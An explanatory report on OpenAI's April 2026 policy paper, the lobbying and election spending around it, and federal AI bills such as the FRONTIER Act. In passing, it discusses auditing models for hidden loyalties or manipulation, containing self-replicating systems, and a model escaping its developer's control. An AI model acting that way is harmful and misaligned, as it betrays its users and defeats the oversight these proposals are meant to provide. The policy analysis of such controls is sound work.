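# Altman's April 2026 AI policy blueprint and the debate over AI executives shaping their own regulation

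## What happened in April 2026, and why did it start an argument?

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*, a 13-page paper on how the United States should prepare for superintelligence. Industrial policy is the use of taxes, subsidies and public investment to steer an economy. Superintelligence usually means software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks, the definition used in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). No such software existed when the paper came out. OpenAI's ideas ranged from a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth to outside audits of the most capable AI models. Several news outlets called the paper a blueprint, though OpenAI spoke only of ideas.

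The argument over the blueprint began within hours, and much of it was about OpenAI's role in writing it. OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, was advising the government on how to tax and regulate its own industry. Congress was preparing to debate AI legislation, and OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign to elect legislators who favour light regulation.

### The launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced the paper in an interview with Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios (2026). He told them that superintelligence was so close and so disruptive that America needed a new social contract, on the scale of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. Progressive reformers in the early 1900s won federal food and drug laws and an income tax, and the New Deal of the 1930s created Social Security and a national minimum wage. Altman named cyberattacks and biological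 attacks as the most immediate dangers. He also argued, crediting a "senior Republican" he had spoken with, that capitalism has depended on a balance between labour and capital, and that AI will tip it heavily towards capital.

Altman said of the ideas in the paper, "Some will be good. Some will be bad." OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), likewise describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI invited comments by email, offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and promised discussions at a new Washington venue that would open in May. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. OpenAI was asking for a public debate while paying for some of the research that would inform it, which is generous or worrying depending on how much one trusts the company.

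The paper is a company document, though Altman's name is on most of the coverage. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, a report for Fortune, attributed it to OpenAI's global affairs team, the department under Chris Lehane that deals with governments. OpenAI wrote in its own newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, that its policy and researcher teams "co-developed" the ideas. The press treated the paper as Altman's because he presented it. He gave the Axios interview, and the same afternoon he discussed the ideas at an OpenAI event with the company's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, and a researcher, Adrien Ecoffet. Axios titled its column "Sam's superintelligence New Deal". Angelo (2026), in a second Fortune report, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, began with Altman wanting Washington to tax AI's winners. Altman told Axios that he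 was only one voice in the company, "obviously, a big one".

The shorthand makes the question about one man's sincerity, when the team that drafted the paper is employed to win policies that suit OpenAI. The ideas may still be good, but the paper is part of the company's dealings with government, and a reader can reasonably compare it with the rest.

### Why the timing mattered

Almost any release date that spring would have looked convenient for OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) noted that the company released the paper as Congress prepared to debate AI legislation. President Trump had signed an order against "burdensome" state rules on AI in December 2025. Angelo reported that in March 2026 Trump had also given Congress a policy framework that discouraged strong state laws. Congressional elections were due in November. OpenAI also had investors to think about. According to Quartz's *OpenAI’s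 policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, a recent funding round had valued the company at about $852 billion, and it might sell shares to the public by the end of the year.

Fear of the technology was also rising. That same week, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, only to selected organisations because the model was too good at finding serious software flaws. Mother Jones (2026), which called the policy paper a "desperate PR move", noted that OpenAI was planning a similarly restricted release of its own next model.

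These circumstances fit more than one motive. A company about to sell shares gains if investors think its product is inevitable and its managers responsible, but a company that sincerely expected an upheaval would also publish when legislators were about to act. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* presented the paper as something OpenAI could point to if the Democrats won in November, and noted how convenient it was that the paper appeared on the same day as a damaging article about Altman. The shared date is weak evidence of a plan, but it did affect how people read the paper.

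### The New Yorker investigation

The damaging article was "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker. It ran to 16,000 words, according to the notes to the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The reporters worked on it for a year and a half and spoke to more than 100 people. According to Tech Brew, they also obtained internal memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. One of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of behaviour he attributed to Altman, beginning with "Lying". Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Some members of OpenAI's board had read such documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with the technology,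 according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days.

Judgements of character from former colleagues deserve some caution, especially when one of them now runs the main competitor. Other parts of the article are more specific and more relevant to policy. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working to keep very advanced AI under human control. Farrow and Marantz reported that the team received around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, before the company dissolved it. They also wrote that while Altman publicly welcomed regulation "he quietly lobbied against it". Mother Jones connected this passage to earlier reports that OpenAI had tried to weaken the European Union's AI law. OpenAI published its paper proposing audits and safety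 rules on the same day as the article, which gave readers of both an obvious reason to ask whether the company meant what it proposed.

Altman responded that Friday, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. It bounced off and hurt nobody. In a statement that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduces at length, he called the article "incendiary" and suggested that he had underestimated the power of words. He admitted that he was averse to conflict and had handled the quarrel with his former board badly, and he apologised to people he had hurt. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

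### The companies with a stake

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, advertising, and access to its models for other businesses. Altman leads the company, and Greg Brockman is its president. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) put its revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026 and its users at 1.2 billion a week, although the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash during the year and had moved its IPO to 2027. A company in that position would struggle with laws that delay new products or differ from state to state. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI bills (Fortune, 2025). *Reimagining government + business + AI* (Axios, 2026) summed up Lehane's view of the industry's needs as light regulation and government contracts.

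Anthropic sells the Claude models, mainly to businesses. Former OpenAI employees founded it (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), and Amodei is its chief executive. On 19 November 2026 it became the first major AI laboratory to list on a stock exchange, in a record sale that raised $81.3 billion by CBS News' count (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so a law requiring safety work of everyone would probably cost it less than its rivals. But its own models would be held back by any law that held back powerful models.

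Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, still runs it. It had no part in the April paper, but it lobbies on the same laws. Meta (2026) reported the launch of its first frontier model with its results for the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that quarter's $64.60 billion revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta's exposure differs from that of a company that mainly sells AI, because rules on recommendation systems or on chatbots that children use could affect the advertising business that pays for everything else.

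### The terms of the fight

California and New York have both passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and other states could follow with different laws. Under federal preemption, a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that sell across the country have a legitimate reason to want a single rulebook, because it saves them money. The dispute is over what that rulebook would contain. If Congress cancels the state laws and puts little in their place, the companies will have escaped regulation, but a strict national standard could protect the public better than before.

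Under pre-release approval, or licensing, a company may not release a model until a government body permits it. American drug makers already work under such a rule. Licensing is stricter than a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a company's models or safety practices but may have no power to stop a release. Getting approval would take every developer time, but a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a small one. A large company that asks for licensing may therefore be seeking protection from competitors as well as safety.

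Companies press for the rules they want partly through lobbying, which is direct contact with legislators and officials. Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter, and journalists take their figures from these lobbying disclosures. The disclosures list subjects and bills, but lobbyists need not say which side they took. They also generally leave out spending on persuading the public, for instance with a policy paper.

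Election money moves through other bodies. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors. Leading the Future, a network that Brockman and a group of technology investors largely fund, works through super PACs and favours light regulation under one national rulebook. A 501(c)(4) group is a non-profit that may engage in politics within limits and need not publish its donors. One such group, Public First Action, belongs to a rival network, Public First, that wants stronger AI safeguards and receives part of its money from Anthropic and Amodei. A super PAC may accept money from a 501(c)(4) group, and the public can then see the group's name but not always who funded it.

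Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The term describes a result, so a company's self-serving proposal is not capture by itself. Legislators who take a company's advice haven't necessarily been captured either, because the advice may be good.

### What the two sides disagree about

There are good reasons to listen to the companies. Their staff see the most capable models months before anyone else and know from their own tests what goes wrong. Governments have also been slow. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* accepts that people should suspect self-interest in whatever large technology companies propose, but still judges the blueprint more comprehensive than anything public authorities had produced. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that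 most governments were still treating AI as a technology problem when it was a structural change in the economy.

Velasco also called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out", which is hard to dispute because several of the paper's ideas could benefit the company commercially. The New Republic pointed out that if the government declares access to AI essential to taking part in the economy, OpenAI gains customers. Allen and VandeHei described the paper as "a play to shape regulation before regulation shapes them". Their employer has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which it disclosed beneath the column.

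A proposal can enrich its author and still be good policy, so OpenAI's motives are a poor basis for settling the matter. It seems more useful to ask whether the company supports binding versions of its own ideas when they would hurt its interests, and whether its lobbying and its executives' political donations support the same policies as its published paper. By 6 April there was already some evidence on the second question, and it was awkward for OpenAI. Leading the Future, whose biggest donor was Brockman, had been campaigning against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's law on AI safety and transparency.

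## What does the blueprint propose, and whom would it bind?

The blueprint binds nobody. It contains no draft law, and OpenAI mostly describes what policymakers "could" do or "should explore". Of its 20 ideas, 11 are about building an open economy and nine are about building a resilient society. The ideas focus first on the United States, though OpenAI says the conversation "must ultimately be global".

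If Congress enacted the ideas, some would cost AI companies money or subject their models to outside inspection, while others would bring them customers and electricity. The size of these effects is hard to estimate because OpenAI gave almost no numbers. The table covers the nine ideas that would matter most to AI companies and to people who lose work. "Open" marks a point that OpenAI's description leaves undecided.

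| Idea | Who would act | Who would pay | What companies would have to do | Rate, threshold, agency or legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Government and AI companies together | Open | Help to decide how to seed the fund, with no duty to contribute | None |
| Taxes on capital | Congress | Investors and companies | Pay whatever taxes Congress chose | Several kinds of tax, no rates |
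| Adaptive safety nets | Government | Open | Nothing specific | Automatic thresholds, but no measure or level |
| Right to AI | Government | Open, probably taxpayers | Nothing specific | None |
| Grid expansion | Government, utilities and investors | Taxpayers and investors; data centres for their own energy | Cover their data centres' energy costs | Credits, subsidies or equity stakes; a narrow federal power over transmission lines |
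| Audits | Government and private auditors | Open | Submit the most capable models to audits before and after release, at some future date | A larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); no test for which models count |
| Containment playbooks | Government, with developers | Open | Open | None |
| Incident reporting | Government and companies | Open | Share information on failures, misuse and near misses | No agency; open whether compulsory |
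| Corporate governance | Companies | Companies | Adopt a public-interest structure and give to charity | Public benefit corporation |

### The fund and the taxes

The public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people with no savings to invest. It would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in the businesses that adopt their products. It could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to a passage of the paper that Futurism quotes. OpenAI does not say where the first money would come from and leaves governments and the industry to settle that, so a company would be free to contribute nothing.

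The best-known public funds receive a fixed share of a particular income. According to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a Substack commentary on the paper, Norway fills its fund by taxing oil at about 78 per cent, and Alaska's constitution sets aside a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. President Trump ordered his officials in February 2025 to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, but OpenAI did not connect its own idea for a fund to that order.

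Whether such a fund is worth having depends on the size of the contribution. Altman has also suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. At the company's spring valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4 per cent of their value every year, each person would receive about $5 annually.

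In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much larger transfer. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that the public would gain voting rights and board seats as well as money. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's half would yield about $50 per person a year. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article on his Senate website, Sanders cites OpenAI's paper as an industry endorsement of the idea. This reading is generous, because OpenAI had endorsed a fund without offering it any shares or votes.

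A fund that held AI shares would compensate people best in the future that OpenAI expects, where AI companies prosper while wages fall behind. If the AI boom ended in a recession, the payouts would shrink just as jobs became scarce. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the plan to enrolling every citizen in a mutual fund for generative AI, which would tie social programmes to the industry's success. Voters with such a stake might also hesitate to support rules that cut AI companies' profits.

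OpenAI expects AI to raise corporate profits and capital gains while reducing the share of income earned as wages. Taxes on wages would then bring in less for programmes such as Social Security. As remedies, OpenAI lists higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, higher taxes on corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor". It would combine these with incentives, modelled on the tax credits for research and development, for firms that keep and retrain their workers.

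Each of these taxes would affect OpenAI differently. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, so it will probably have little profit for a corporate income tax to reach for some time. A capital gains tax would fall on its shareholders when they sold their shares. A tax on automated labour might fall on OpenAI's customers, who would then have less reason to replace workers with its products. OpenAI can therefore endorse higher taxes on capital at little cost to itself until Congress chooses one and sets a rate.

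### Access to AI, and the electricity to run it

The "Right to AI" would make access to AI a basic public service, which OpenAI compares to mass literacy, electricity and the internet. It would include training and free or low-cost access. OpenAI mentions schools, libraries and underserved communities as places where people might otherwise lack access.

A right normally places a duty on somebody, but OpenAI does not say whom a person without access could hold to account. The government might buy subscriptions from companies such as OpenAI and hand them out, which would increase the companies' revenue. It might instead make the companies help pay for access, as American telephone companies contribute to a federal fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. Or it could run a public service on models that anyone can download for free. Salvaggio reads the proposal as a request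 for subsidies, but OpenAI asks in its newsletter only for "affordable, widespread availability", which fits all three approaches.

OpenAI is more specific about the electricity grid. It suggests that the government lower the cost of capital for energy projects through investment credits, subsidies or equity stakes. A "narrow federal authority" would speed up construction of power lines between regions when the national interest required it. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported proposals for financial incentives for utilities and easier access to advanced conductors, wires that carry more power than standard ones. OpenAI has an obvious interest in these measures. Its Stargate data-centre programme involves $500 billion of planned investment and nearly 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*.

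In the same part of the paper, OpenAI says that data centres should "pay their own way" on energy so that households do not subsidise them. The two requests are compatible only in the narrow sense that a data centre can pay its electricity bill in full and still benefit from public money if taxpayers have made the power lines and power stations cheaper to build. Equity stakes, unlike credits and subsidies, would at least give the public a share of any profit. It would also be hard to check whether data centres were paying their way. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, points out in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* that OpenAI does not ask for mandatory disclosure of the centres' energy and water use.

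### Work, and a safety net with a trigger

Six more of the economic ideas would require little from AI companies. Workers would get a formal say in how their employers use AI, though OpenAI does not mention collective bargaining. Employers would share the savings from AI through better benefits or shorter hours, starting with trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. Health cover and retirement savings would follow workers from job to job. People who lost their jobs could get small grants and ready-made contracts to start businesses that run on AI, or move into childcare, eldercare and teaching with public support. A network of laboratories would use AI to test scientific hypotheses. The new businesses and the laboratories would probably be customers of companies like OpenAI.

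The adaptive safety net could do more for people who lose work. OpenAI wants the government to first make existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, work reliably at scale. The government would then define a temporary package of cash, training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced to take worse-paid jobs. The package would start automatically when measures of disruption passed set thresholds, so Congress would not have to pass a new law during a crisis. The principle is sound, and economists have long studied spending that rises automatically in a downturn. But OpenAI does not propose specific measures, thresholds or a source of funding.

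An invented example shows how much depends on those choices. Suppose a state has a labour force of one million, of whom 40,000, or 4 per cent, are unemployed. Within a year, companies use AI to eliminate 30,000 of the state's 100,000 customer service jobs. Of the people who held them, 12,000 find other work, mostly for less pay, 10,000 stop looking, and 8,000 are still searching. Statisticians do not count people who have stopped looking as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the unemployment rate rises only to 4.8 per cent (48,000 of 990,000).

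The state has promised every displaced worker $1,000 a month for six months if the trigger is met. For 30,000 people, that would cost $180 million. Suppose also that employers admit that AI was the cause in only 6,000 of the layoffs.

| Measure | Reading after one year | Threshold | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | Nothing |
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 4.5% | $180 million |
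| Jobs lost in any one occupation | 30% | 10% | $180 million |
| Layoffs that employers blame on AI, as a share of the labour force | 0.6% | 1% | Nothing |

The same 30,000 people lose the same jobs in every row. The unemployment rate leaves out most of them, because 22,000 have either found worse jobs or stopped looking. The occupational measure includes them, but it would also be triggered if employers moved their call centres abroad, and taxpayers would then be paying for job losses that AI didn't cause. A measure based on employers' explanations relies on companies that may prefer not to blame AI.

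The extra help could also end before any of the lost jobs came back. If customer service jobs fell by another 5 per cent in the second year, from 70,000 to 66,500, the annual loss would be below the 10 per cent threshold and the help would stop. An industry that wanted to keep the cost down could support the safety net in public while lobbying for the 5.5 per cent threshold.

OpenAI later paid for two projects that deal with this problem, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two Washington think tanks, will link observable signs of disruption to policy responses for low, moderate and high levels of job loss. The Progressive Policy Institute, another think tank, will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which would pay out after broad changes in an occupation. This insurance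 is closer to the third row of the table than to the first two.

### Controls on the most capable models

OpenAI bases its ideas on resilience on the premise that without effective mitigation "people will be harmed". Audits are the idea most likely to bind OpenAI itself. OpenAI wants to strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and to have auditing standards developed in coordination with national security agencies. The government would also encourage a network of auditors to form. Eventually, a "narrow set of highly capable models" that pose national security risks would need audits before and after release. OpenAI asks the government to prepare for this requirement, so companies would have no new duty in the meantime.

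Auditors might look for what OpenAI calls "manipulative behaviors or hidden loyalties". A model with a hidden loyalty would secretly serve somebody other than its users, such as a person who had tampered with its training. Ordinary use might never reveal this, which is a good argument for giving outside specialists deep access to a model.

Much would depend on how the government defined the narrow set of models. It could use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is simple to check but becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Testing what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but somebody would have to test every plausible model to find out which ones belonged in the set. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to keep the developer happy, and OpenAI's summary of the idea does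 not address this.

The blueprint would exempt models below the threshold from the "stronger controls" to preserve "a vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems". Nemitz, who quotes both phrases, suspects that the result would be a barrier that only rich companies could cross. But the exemption seems to favor small companies, since the audits would apply to OpenAI and its largest rivals and spare most start-ups. His concern is stronger for a small company whose model is about to cross the threshold, because the company would take on a large company's costs without its revenue.

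According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI calls for "coordinated playbooks to contain dangerous AI systems" that are already in the world. OpenAI describes cases in which developers are "unwilling or unable to limit access", or in which the systems are "autonomous and capable of replicating themselves". A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually switch it off. Once people have downloaded or stolen a model, nobody can recall every copy, so governments would need to work with companies that rent out computing power. OpenAI's outline does not specify who would order containment or whether a company would have to comply.

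Incident reporting would give the authorities information that companies can now often keep to themselves. OpenAI wants it to cover failures, misuse and near misses, including cases where a model showed unexpected capabilities or "concerning internal reasoning". Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. They are also the easiest incidents for a company to hide, since there is no victim to complain. Under a voluntary system, the most conscientious companies would therefore tend to report the most and look the most dangerous. OpenAI writes of a system "for companies to share information", which could be voluntary or compulsory.

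The proposal on corporate governance is unusual in naming a legal form. OpenAI says that frontier AI companies should adopt structures such as the public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, and should commit to substantial, long-term charitable giving. OpenAI has itself been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. According to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, its conversion lifted the caps on investors' profits and left its original non-profit with 26 per cent of the shares. The essay adds that there is no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to enforce such a company's public mission. The legal form would not constrain OpenAI much, because directors can satisfy it by considering the public.

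Some of the five other ideas in this group would restrain or organise governments more than companies. OpenAI wants clear legal limits on how governments use AI, and an international network of AI institutes that would share information about risks and respond to crises. It also proposes better tools against cyber and biological misuse, ways for people to verify what an AI system produced or did, and a formal process for the public to influence how AI systems are designed and what values they follow. Salvaggio observes that OpenAI could start the public process immediately, without any law.

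### What the 20 ideas leave out

None of the ideas addresses federal preemption, although OpenAI had asked for protection from state AI bills a year earlier. This makes the audit proposal hard to judge, because national audits could be a minimum that states are free to exceed or a maximum that might force California and New York to give up stricter rules. A company could sincerely support the audits either way, but a national maximum would also free it from the state laws.

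The blueprint's proposals also do not settle who must compensate people harmed by an AI model. Better records of what an AI system did could help investigators trace the harm to a developer or a user, but would not require either to pay. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that called for similar audits and incident reports, would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms. Under OpenAI's blueprint, victims of a disaster would have to rely on existing law, and the developer might cite a clean audit in its defence.

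OpenAI's list gives nobody the power to block a model that fails an audit before release, so the audits would not amount to pre-release approval. A company whose model fails might have to fix the fault, or it might only have to file the report and launch on schedule. For a company racing its competitors, whether a failed audit could delay a launch is probably the most important detail in the paper.

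OpenAI writes that its aim is "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture but to protect children". It also cautions against burdening smaller companies, and the exemption for less powerful models is consistent with that. But none of the 20 ideas would stop officials from taking jobs at the companies they oversee, or make companies disclose their contacts with the people who write the audit standards. Several would have companies work more closely with the government, by helping it design the fund and prepare for emergencies. Nemitz also found no mention of antitrust enforcement, the usual remedy when a few companies become too powerful.

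### What became of the inbox, the grants and the workshop

OpenAI had invited the public to refine or challenge its ideas, and it followed through at least in part. On 17 August 2026 it awarded grants to 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models. The cash averages about $71,000 per project, and OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes at its late-November revenue of about $50 billion a year. OpenAI said that more than 400 people and organisations had responded to its call for proposals. It had given the same figure in June for responses to the feedback inbox, so the inbox apparently took in both comments and grant applications. The figure doesn't show how many people criticised the ideas or what they objected to. OpenAI's August announcement does not mention the Washington workshop it had planned to open in May.

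The recipients are independent organisations in the United States, Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. Several are working on gaps in the paper. The European Centre for International Political Economy will try to turn the Right to AI into a practical framework. The Abundance Institute will compare how US states expand their electricity supply for data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs of AI systems that improve themselves without control, and rules for when companies should alert governments.

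The Tax Foundation, an American research group, will study how AI could change the balance between taxes on wages and taxes on capital. It will judge the options by their neutrality, simplicity, transparency, stability and economic efficiency. OpenAI's summary does not list fairness between rich and poor among the tests, even though the proposal began with the worry that AI's gains would go to a few.

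Nine of the funded projects concern the economy and five concern resilience. None is about outside audits of frontier models, the idea that would constrain OpenAI most directly. Applicants chose their own subjects, so this may only reflect what they submitted. The projects run for six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027.

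## What AI legislation was Congress weighing, and what has become of it?

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety when OpenAI published the blueprint, and it still had not by early December 2026. In between, a Republican and a Democrat in the House wrote detailed rules for the largest developers, Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block unsafe models, and President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the main AI companies. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

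Legislators were most divided over federal preemption, which the blueprint had left out.

### The federal position in April

The White House wanted a single national standard for AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so in March 2026 he took his policy framework to Congress.

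An earlier attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The ban was hard to defend, even for senators who disliked state regulation, because it would not have replaced the state safety rules with federal ones.

Two Senate bills from September 2025 started from very different positions. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation programme before release, which comes close to pre-release approval. Neither bill was mainly about state law. A year later, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or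 help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

The states had moved faster. Built In, a technology news site, cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of more than 100 AI laws in 38 states in the first half of 2025. That count covers AI laws of every kind, though companies often use such figures to show how heavy the burden has become. Only a few state laws deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois legislators passed a third bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026, a few weeks before the first detailed House proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

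### Why preemption is the main prize

For a company, the obvious saving is paperwork. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control during a test. California gives the developer 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. The developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, but it still has to check two legal definitions and file with two agencies. If ten more states passed their own laws, it might have to do this twelve times for one event.

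That is a nuisance for a company of OpenAI's size, but hardly a threat. Preemption would help the largest companies mainly by sparing them the cost of future state laws. Any state could require developers to get approval before releasing a model, or to pay for harm their models cause. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state would in practice set the rule for the whole country. With preemption, a company would have to persuade Congress instead of fifty state legislatures, and it would know the rules before it committed billions of dollars to a new model.

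Small developers have a better claim to relief from paperwork. California's AB 2013 requires companies of every size to publish summaries of their training data.

Another argument for national rules doesn't depend on costs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". A model from a state with no safety law can harm people in California. And when California's rule becomes the national one in practice, people in the other 49 states have had no vote on it.

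The danger for the public is a federal law that is weaker than California's and stops other states from passing stronger ones. Preemption without any federal standard, which the Senate rejected in 2025, would be worse. Once companies had preemption, they would have less reason to support a federal safety law, because they would gain little from it. This is why the two sides argue so much about whether preemption or the safety law should come first, and whether preemption should expire.

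### The House bill

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June, covering safety, the workforce, research and education. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents, undergo audits and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. They would also have to hire private "independent verification organizations", licensed by CAISI, to judge whether those plans reduced the risks enough. CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

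In return, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. These included the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose main requirements the draft would have made national. It would also have overridden California's law on training data, without making that law's requirements national. It would have left in place state laws on how people use AI, along with ordinary product liability claims. The preemption would have expired after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. The expiry would also have given companies a reason to keep negotiating.

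Organisations representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The legal research institute LawAI called the draft the best federal framework introduced so far but advised Congress not to pass it. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

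The sponsors moved in roughly that direction. On 23 July, they joined two more Republicans and two more Democrats in introducing the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the new sponsors, called the risk "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect" in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

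The bill would sort developers into three tiers, which Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties, on top of those of the tier above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; join a public register |
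| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all be in the top tier, and ordinary start-ups would have no duties. But the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $20 billion on a very capable model.

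A new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The under secretary could raise the thresholds as the industry grew. Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them, a power that might matter more as training becomes more efficient.

The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The bill does not cover job losses or the harm that chatbots may do to individual users. Verifiers would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard sets no upper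 limit on risk, so a quite dangerous model could pass if it promised enormous benefits. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers had stayed independent of the industry, but these reports could only expose problems after they arose.

The largest change from the June draft would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A verifier who discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

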